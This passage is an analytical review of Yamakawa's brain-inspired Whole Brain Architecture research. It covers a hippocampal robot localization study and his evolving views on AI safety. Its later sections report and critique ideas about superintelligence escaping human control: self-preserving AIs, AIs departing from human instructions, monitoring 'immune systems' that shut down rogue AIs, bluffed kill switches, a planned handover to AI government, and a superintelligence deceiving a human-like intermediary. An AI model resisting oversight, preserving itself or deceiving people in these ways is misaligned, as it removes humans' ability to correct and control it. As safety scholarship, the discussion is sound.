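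The hippocampal model is narrower but follows the method more closely. It builds on *Hippocampal formation-inspired probabilistic generative model* (2021), in which Akira Taniguchi, Fukawa and Yamakawa turned the region's anatomy into a probabilistic design. In *Hippocampal formation-inspired global self-localization* (2024), Nakashima, Otake and colleagues tested a version of it on the kidnapped robot problem, in which someone moves a robot and the robot has to detect that it is no longer at its estimated position.

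The standard method, Monte Carlo localization, keeps a large set of guesses about the robot's position. As the robot moves, the program moves the guesses too and favours those that match the laser scanner readings. Once the guesses have converged on one place, few or none will be near the robot's new position after a kidnapping. An improved version spreads the guesses out from the old position when the readings stop matching, but it can settle on a similar-looking spot nearby.

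Nakashima and colleagues combined the standard method with a neural network that learned from the robot's camera. They built two versions. One combines two parts of the hippocampus, CA1 and CA3, in a single variable, and the other gives each part its own variable. In both, the standard method supplies 75 per cent of the position guesses and the network supplies the rest.

They ran four kidnapping scenarios in two simulated homes, with 20 trials of each. A trial counted as a success if, at least once after the kidnapping, the estimated position was within half a metre of the true position and the estimated heading was within about six degrees of the true heading.

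| Method | Recoveries in 80 trials |
| --- | --- |
| Standard localization | 1 |
| Improved localization | 14 |
| Hippocampal model, CA1 and CA3 combined | 9 |
| Hippocampal model, CA1 and CA3 separate | 69 |

The results were mixed in the 14 scenarios where nobody moved the robot. Each hippocampal version had the lowest average error in five of them, and the improved standard method had the lowest in four.

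The 69 recoveries are impressive, but the comparison with the conventional methods does not isolate the effect of brain-like structure. Those methods used the laser scanner and the robot's wheel movements. The hippocampal models also had a camera, and had trained on about six hours of driving in one home and three in the other. The extra information could explain much of the difference.

Comparing the two hippocampal versions is fairer, since both had the camera. Nakashima and colleagues conclude that the structure of the hippocampal formation is a main reason for its abilities, but there is a simpler explanation. The successful version estimates the robot's position from the current image, while the other relies on its previous state and so carries the old mistake forward. An engineer could have made the same improvement without studying the hippocampus. The anatomy may still have helped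 the team find a good design, as the WBA approach promises, but the experiment can't show that they needed it.

The robot also received a finished map and did not use its position estimates to decide where to go. The model therefore covers one ability of one brain region and its neighbours. No system described in this research comes close to covering the whole brain. In 2021, *A Whole Brain Probabilistic Generative Model* described existing systems of its kind as having "very limited brain functions". In a 2025 talk, Akira Taniguchi presented the same prototype alongside the hippocampal model and listed scaling up among the remaining problems. He also hoped to build a robot that adapts its route to emotion, using the combined wiring of the hippocampus and amygdala.

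### Money, people and outside use

Yamakawa's approach has an established but small place in Japanese research. His government grant of ¥74.36 million (roughly half a million US dollars) supports work at the University of Tokyo from June 2022 to March 2027. Yamakawa is a principal researcher there, and Yoshimasa Tawatsuji, who also belongs to WBAI, is a project assistant professor. Akira Taniguchi of Ritsumeikan is a co-investigator.

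The grant belongs to a larger programme on how animals change their behaviour. Yamakawa's team records the wiring of the brain regions that other teams study and proposes what the parts compute. For some experiments, it also plans to build software and compare the software's behaviour with the animals' behaviour and neural activity. The government is therefore supporting the method largely as a tool for neuroscience, so the grant is weak evidence that reviewers expect the method to produce AGI.

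The approach also features regularly at the annual conference of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence. Yamakawa helped organise the session *統合AIへの展望* (2023), or "Prospects for Integrated AI", and another series of talks in 2025. In that series, the project's co-founder Ichisugi and colleagues proposed a separate design for brain-like AGI in *強化学習で行動・推論・対話の制御プログラムを獲得する脳型AGIアーキテクチャの設計* (2025). Their system is modelled largely on the prefrontal cortex and learns by reinforcement how to act, reason and hold a conversation.

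WBAI held its first international workshop online in July 2024, with a keynote by Doya, four talks and a lesson on preparing data. It held a second in Tokyo in February 2025 and a third that November at ICONIP, an international conference on neural networks. The workshops give designers a place to publish and also bring in people from outside the founding group. *Data for Brain Reference Architecture of YS24LongitudinallySegmentedDistalCA1andPeriphery* (Suzuki, Honda and colleagues, 2024) presents a dataset from the first workshop that divides the hippocampal wiring in detail. Two of its co-authors, Yoshiko Honda and Shinya Ohara, had published their own anatomical studies of the region.

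Doya is also WBA's main link to Brain/MINDS 2.0, a national programme to build a "digital brain". Brain/MINDS's *Development of The Digital Brain* names him as leader of its project on building models from brain data. He supervised the two designs for the cortical circuit, but a University of Tokyo laboratory and a private fellowship paid for them. WBA's connection to the programme therefore seems to depend more on Doya than on any formal role.

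There is less evidence that others use the designs independently of Yamakawa, who co-wrote all of these datasets and the hippocampal robot study. Researchers at other institutions are willing to work with him, and the designs now cover areas in which they have expertise. A stronger sign of success would be a team building useful software from a published design without his help.

### Frontier AI and the search for a design

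The main argument for copying the brain was that engineers face too many possible AGI designs to search without a guide. The AI industry has since found a very productive design without copying the brain. According to *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), companies are investing hundreds of billions of dollars a year, nearly all of it in transformers, a type of neural network, trained on huge datasets. The resulting models pass professional exams, write working code, fix bugs, and generate images and video. *Bridging Brains and Machines* (2025) describes large language models as the closest approximation to AGI so far.

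Artificial neural networks began as an imitation of biological ones, but the designers of these models did not copy the brain's layout. A transformer also repeats the same basic building block many times, which weakens the premise that general ability requires a different mechanism for each of many functions. The brain's layout may still be a good design, perhaps even a better one. But engineers have built systems with broad abilities without it, so the search argument is much weaker now than it was in 2015.

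Yamakawa can reply that he wants an AI that resembles people, which high performance alone does not provide. In *1st International Whole Brain Architecture Workshop* (2024), an invitation to the event, he wrote that systems with brain-like architectures are inherently easier to interpret and more compatible with humans. The success of transformers does not refute this claim, but to support it, his group needs to show that its software works internally like a brain. So far it has little evidence of this beyond the hippocampal model, in which some units became active at particular places and others stayed constant everywhere. Nakashima and colleagues compare this pattern to the selective activity of neurons in CA3.

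Another reply concerns lifelong learning. Tadahiro Taniguchi and his co-authors wanted a robot that keeps learning from its own experience, as an infant does, and argued in 2021 that AI trained on human-labelled examples could not do this. That criticism applies less to language models, which learn mostly by predicting unlabelled text. *NeuroAI and Beyond* makes a more current version of the point, that the industry relies on massive but static datasets. Continual learning is a reasonable goal, but a system can achieve it without being organised like a brain, so the argument supports the WBA approach only if that organisation makes continual learning easier.

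Akira Taniguchi supports using the approach in robots. He argued in 2025 that large AI models for controlling them need a great deal of data and computing power, and that a single model still cannot do everything. Separate modules might learn from less data, and programmers could replace one without retraining the rest. But he also plans to build transformers into his modules, and his group already uses a language model to plan a robot's actions. If this continues, the brain's layout may end up as a way to organise components that the wider AI industry developed. He has also asked whether researchers could use a whole-brain design to compare language models with the human brain and make the models more like it.

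*NeuroAI and Beyond* argues more broadly for continuing to explore alternatives because the industry has bet heavily on one kind of architecture and on language, which appeared late in brain evolution. This is a good argument for funding a variety of approaches, but it does not favour WBA over other brain-inspired research. The paper also acknowledges that larger versions of current systems may well continue to improve.

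The best defence of the work is that it can help brain science even if AGI arrives by another route. Tadahiro Taniguchi and his co-authors argue that neuroscientists can criticise a model more specifically when its variables are clearly defined, and that their criticism can show AI researchers what the model lacks. The designs for the cortical circuit and the eye-movement reflex already make predictions specific enough to criticise. The value of these predictions depends on whether experimenters test them, regardless of how well transformers write code.

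## Yamakawa's case for beneficial AI, 2017 to 2026

Another reason Yamakawa wants to copy the brain is that he expects a human-like AI to be better for people. In 2017 he expected humans to keep control over the general direction of a society full of AI, but since 2024 he has also been preparing for the possibility that they can't.

### An AI that thinks like a person

In the Future of Life Institute's *Understanding Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), the edited version of his interview, Yamakawa said the WBA approach should make it easier to create an AI with the same behaviour and sense of values as humans. He also expected people to find it comparatively easy to communicate with an AI designed to think like them, even once AI exceeds human intelligence.

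The claim about communication is plausible, because a system that divides the world into roughly the same objects, places and motives as people do would probably misunderstand their requests less often. The claim about values is much weaker. Almost everyone has the same overall brain layout, yet people disagree about many moral questions and some people are cruel, so the layout can't determine which values an AI has. At most it might give the AI a human-like way of acquiring values, and people would still have to teach it good ones.

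Yamakawa also thought that AGI had to be shared by everybody to be beneficial. WBAI's mission was to make human-friendly AGI a public good through open collaboration. He thought the greatest benefit would be faster progress in science and technology, which could help with environmental problems, food and space colonisation. But he expected AI to widen the gap between people who profit from it and people who don't, and feared the resulting anger could lead to war.

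Yamakawa hoped for "an ecosystem of shared intelligent agents", a society of augmented humans and public AIs. He said that no human could completely understand this society, but that humans could still control its basic direction and should distribute its wealth to everyone. He did not explain how they would control it without fully understanding it.

The interview also contains a good argument against openness, though Yamakawa did not use it that way. He compared a safe world to a large field where people carry only bamboo spears, and a technologically advanced one to a small room full of bombs, where any one person can kill everybody. Ten people in the room might watch and trust one another, but ten billion could not. He thought there would inevitably be periods when defences lagged behind new weapons. If AGI helps people make such weapons, publishing its design gives more people the means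 to make them. Open development stops one company from keeping the benefits to itself, but thousands of people could still misuse the technology. The risk is small while the published designs are mostly wiring diagrams, but it would be large if someone turned them into a working AGI.

Yamakawa did not think it was too early to work on safety, and he wanted researchers to develop several methods for calculating the existential risk from AGI. He also pointed to the ethical guidelines of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence, whose ninth principle calls on future AI to follow the same ethical principles as AI researchers, though the hard part is finding a way to achieve this.

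He also felt, in what he called "a very personal view", that intelligence itself was worth preserving, and that people's main concern might eventually widen from the survival of the human race to the survival of intelligence. On that view, a future could be good even if humans were no longer at the centre of it, which is not what most people would mean by beneficial AI.

In his 2021 paper, Yamakawa expected AI built from a BRA to reproduce human abilities almost exactly, so researchers could use it to study mental illness and cognitive impairment. They could also use what they know about human impairments to deal with problem behaviour in the AI. For example, if a brain-like agent kept taking bad gambles, engineers could ask which brain circuits are involved when people gamble compulsively, and then inspect the matching components.

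This would give them somewhere to start looking, and they could change the program directly, which a psychiatrist cannot do with a patient. But the idea works only for faults that have a human equivalent. A mistake in the code that joins two modules, or a badly specified reward, may produce behaviour that looks like a human disorder but has an unrelated cause.

### From brain-like parts to safe AI

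By 2024, Yamakawa was emphasising interpretability, which is how well people can work out what an AI is doing and why. In his invitation to the first WBA workshop, Yamakawa didn't argue for his claim that brain-like systems are easier to interpret and more compatible with people, but the reasoning is probably something like this:

1. Each component matches a known brain circuit, so people can use neuroscience to understand what it does.
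2. The system works by human-like mechanisms, so people can predict its behaviour and get along with it more easily.
3. An AI that people can understand and get along with is less likely to harm them.

In April 2025, Yamakawa asked in *Invitation to Submit* (2025) for papers on interpretability, ethical alignment and safety for "Toward Safe Brain-Inspired AI", a session at the ICONIP conference. The session, held that November, lasted an hour and had three papers, according to the programme of ICONIP 2025 (2025). Nakashima, Yamakawa and two colleagues wrote one on interpretable anomaly detection in a model of spatial cognition inspired by the hippocampal formation. Hiro Taiyo Hamada and Yuto Harada wrote about alignment using a network of psychological concepts. Yusuke Hayashi, an AI safety researcher, wrote about the spread of beliefs among agents based on large language models.

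The programme gives no results for any of them. Judging by its subject, the hippocampal paper comes closest to testing whether brain-like components are easier to interpret. Hayashi's paper is about language models, so it can't show much about software organised like the brain. The most convincing test would be to plant the same fault in a brain-like system and in a conventional system of similar ability, and compare how quickly engineers find it.

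There are good reasons to doubt that the brain-like system would win easily. Knowing which part of the brain a component stands for doesn't tell an engineer what the component has learned. Nakashima and colleagues' hippocampal robot model, for example, learned an internal representation of 200 numbers. An engineer can tell from the design that these numbers help the robot find its position, but not what the 57th one means. One of the model's two versions learned sparser features, which are usually easier to interpret, so the structure may help, but someone still has to study the numbers.

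The labels can also be wrong. For the many circuits that neuroscientists don't yet understand, a component's label is the designers' hypothesis, and there is little independent neuroscience to check it against. An engineer who trusts a wrong label may stop investigating and end up worse off than one who has no label.

Human-likeness also does not guarantee safety, since people lie, hold grudges and start wars with the same brain layout that WBA aims to copy. An AI that understood people well could be better at both helping and manipulating them. Predictability is a more promising benefit, because people have long experience of human motives and might recognise greed or jealousy in a machine sooner than they would recognise something alien, although humans often succeed in deceiving one another.

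Mineault and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, take a more favourable view. They call humans an attractive model for safe AI because humans are the only known agents with general intelligence. Humans also cope with unfamiliar conditions, explore the world safely, understand what others mean and cooperate. The paper attributes these strengths to the brain's architecture and learning algorithms, which engineers could in principle imitate. According to a summary by RealKM (2026), robustness in this sense includes failing gracefully when something unexpected happens and keeping track of uncertainty.

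An AI with these properties would cause fewer accidents. The properties would do much less to stop an AI with a harmful goal, since a robust and cautious agent may pursue such a goal more effectively than a clumsy one. Mineault and colleagues themselves say that intelligence can drive progress and well-being when it comes with cooperation and safety mechanisms. Several of their proposals also don't involve copying anatomy, such as fine-tuning an existing AI on brain data or using the methods of neuroscience to study its internal workings. Their paper is therefore a better argument for involving neuroscientists in AI safety than for WBA.

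In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom warned that AI partly inspired by the brain could be especially unsafe. A faithful emulation of a person should inherit that person's motives, but engineers who copy only some of the brain's mechanisms could reproduce the abilities without the motives. Yamakawa partly addresses this by aiming to cover the whole brain, including regions involved in emotion, such as the amygdala. But he uses the brain only as a coarse reference, so his designers have to leave out most of the detail, and nobody knows which details make people kind.

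Any resemblance to the brain may also fade. Yamakawa acknowledged in 2021 that software tends to drift away from the brain during development, and he proposes to keep measuring its fidelity. Measurement can reveal the drift without leading anyone to reverse it, because a developer with competitors will probably keep a change that improves the system, even if it makes the system less like the brain.

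Building a human-level AGI could speed up the move away from brain-like designs. Yamakawa predicted in the 2017 interview that such a system could work as an AI researcher and rapidly create many more, all working around the clock. Those AI researchers would have no obvious reason to keep the brain's layout in the next design. Any safety that came from resembling people might then disappear just as the systems became most powerful.

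### Planning for AI that people cannot control

Yamakawa's second line of work starts from the much gloomier assumption that humanity will not be able to control a superintelligence as it wishes. In *Proposing the Post-Singularity Symbiotic Researches* (June 2024), he called for a field that would study how humanity could survive alongside one. He named the field post-singularity symbiosis, the singularity being the point after which superintelligence dominates the world. He described the research as an attempt to build a last bastion, and acknowledged that it may not be needed if superintelligence is more than a century away, if humanity halts its development, or if someone finds a way to control it.

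Yamakawa assumed that superintelligence will probably arrive and people will struggle to stop it, that any superintelligence that lasts will want to preserve itself, and that people should therefore adapt while keeping as many of their present values as they can. The second assumption comes from an argument called instrumental convergence. An AI with almost any goal has a reason to protect itself, because it can achieve that goal more easily if it continues to exist. This could be dangerous even if the AI doesn't hate people, because it may put their welfare second.

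Some of Yamakawa's proposed research is fairly conventional. He wants to simulate societies of many agents to see whether they develop concern for others, and to design social institutions that do not depend on one central authority. He also wants to estimate what use humans would be to a superintelligence, and when they would stop being useful. AI systems have already learned from records of human games, and they might refer to human culture when they develop their own ethics.

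Stranger suggestions include developing a means of attacking a superintelligence with a worldwide electromagnetic pulse, or bluffing it into believing that humans have various kill switches. The stated aim is to push the superintelligence into becoming more robust, but Yamakawa warns that such measures could destroy its trust in humanity. They would probably also fail. The plan to bluff, for example, is posted on the internet, where a superintelligence could read it.

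Yamakawa, Hayashi and Okamoto's technical report *Toward the Post-Singularity Symbiosis Research* (2024) made the well-being of AI part of the goal, alongside that of humans. Yamakawa took this further on 13 June 2025, when he published the Intelligence Symbiosis Manifesto and invited people to sign it. His announcement of a public discussion the following month, *The 1st Intelligence Symbiosis Dialogue* (Yamakawa, 2025), described the manifesto's philosophy as accepting AI as a partner, without masters and servants. He reported more than 170 signatories, but also some hesitation.

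The host was the AI Alignment Network, a Japanese group chaired by Koichi Takahashi, who had led the work on WBA's software platform. AI Alignment Network's *The 1st Intelligence Symbiosis Dialogue Report* lists Yamakawa's four proposals:

- Researchers would develop technologies that guide AIs to form ethical rules of their own that are favourable to humanity. He calls this emergent machine ethics.
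- An "AI immune system" would use AIs to monitor other AIs and control any that went rogue.
- Humans and AIs would defend each other under an international treaty.
- Decentralised human groups that AIs trusted would help to lead a transition from human government, through shared government, to government by AI.

In 2017 Yamakawa meant for humans to control the basic direction of society, but as the last proposal shows, by 2025 he was planning for an orderly handover.

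Someone at the event asked what humans could offer AIs in return. Yamakawa answered that biological societies have built up robustness and redundancy over long periods, and that AIs could use them as a reference. This is probably not enough, because an AI could study how biological societies survive and then no longer need living people, just as a game-playing program can learn from records of human games without needing the players.

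Hitoshi Matsubara, an AI researcher known for his work on shogi, gave a more cheerful example. Shogi programs now beat every human, yet professional players train with them, and the leading player, Sota Fujii, has brought shogi unprecedented attention. Matsubara concluded that AI can be both a tool and a partner. The example is encouraging about people's ability to adapt, but a shogi program has no goals outside the game, so we can infer little from it about a superintelligence with its own goals.

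The participants also discussed why support had grown slowly. They mentioned the human-centred outlook of Christian cultures, an instinctive fear of a more intelligent being, the difficulty of signing when one's employer officially describes AI as a tool, and some people's expectation that AI will overtake humans too quickly for symbiosis to be realistic. The last of these is a strong argument against the manifesto itself, because a mutually beneficial relationship lasts only while each side has something the other wants, and a rapid jump in AI ability could leave humans with very little to offer. One proposed remedy was to aim for many AIs with different values, which the participants compared to the "eight million gods" of Shinto. These AIs might restrain one another, but they might also fight and endanger humans.

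A week later, a second discussion covered the immune system. AI Alignment Network's *The 2nd Intelligence Symbiosis Dialogue Report* describes a worldwide decentralised system that would detect harmful AI activity and quickly isolate the AI or shut it down. The panel discussed shutting down an AI within ten seconds, because interactions among AI agents could set off harmful chain reactions much faster than people could respond.

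Kazuya Saginawa, who runs the AI company bitgrit, asked how anyone would decide what counts as deviant in a society of AIs with different beliefs. Yamakawa replied that evidence should eventually settle disputes about facts, while disputes about values need higher-level rules that let different value systems coexist. This leaves open who would write those rules and why a powerful AI would follow them.

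In a talk before the panel, Hayashi had described his and Takahashi's proof that an AI with the highest theoretically possible intelligence maximises its empowerment, meaning the range of actions open to it. He concluded that such an AI would depart from human instructions and pursue its own objectives, and that an immune system is therefore necessary. The proof is about an idealised agent, so it may not apply to the systems people build. If it does, that is a problem for the immune system too, because the AIs in it would have the same tendency.

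### Whether coexistence needs alignment first

One critic of the manifesto objected that equal coexistence with a superintelligence already requires solving alignment (getting an AI to pursue what people want) or control. Without either, the critic argued, the superintelligence could do things that people consider catastrophic, and eventually it would. A supporter replied that the manifesto implies more work on alignment and control, and that coexistence does not have to be equal. The research is meant partly for a future in which superintelligence is only partly aligned and humans might keep some of what they value even after losing control.

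The reply is reasonable, and some plans for the middle cases are worth having, but the objection still applies to most of the specific proposals. A treaty restrains only an AI that keeps its promises, and an immune system protects people only if enough of the AIs running it have that goal. Yamakawa's 2024 proposal accepted part of the objection, since it included research on aligning AI with human values and argued only that such research was not enough.

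His later language was less accommodating. In *Emergent Machine Ethics* (December 2025), Yamakawa and Endo described AI safety as standing at a crossroads between keeping AI under human control and seeking an egalitarian relationship with it. They focused on ethical norms that diverse intelligences would form for themselves and that would promote symbiosis. The difficulty is ensuring that these norms do promote symbiosis, because AIs could agree on norms that benefit AIs but not humans.

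The work continued into 2026 under its own organisation, the Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter, which AI Alignment Network (2026) introduced in a notice dated 1 January with Yamakawa as chairperson. The network welcomed researchers working on AI immune systems and emergent machine ethics, and left the chapter's mission for later.

Yamakawa has said little about how all this relates to WBA. Neither report from the 2025 discussions gives brain-like AI a role. He makes the clearest connection in his 2024 proposal, where he briefly suggests that a highly interpretable AI, such as a "human brain-morphic AGI", could act as a bridge between humanity and superintelligence. People would talk to the human-like AI, which would explain the superintelligence to them and perhaps help them negotiate. He also presented brain-like AI as a bridge to more advanced AI in his invitation to the July 2024 workshop.

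This would give WBA a purpose even if other designs reached superintelligence first. But if the intermediary is about as intelligent as a person, it may not understand the superintelligence well enough to explain it, and the superintelligence could deceive it as easily as it could deceive a human. If engineers make the intermediary far more intelligent, they can no longer assume that it thinks like a human. Yamakawa asked researchers to consider carefully whether the intermediary could convey a superintelligence's intentions accurately.
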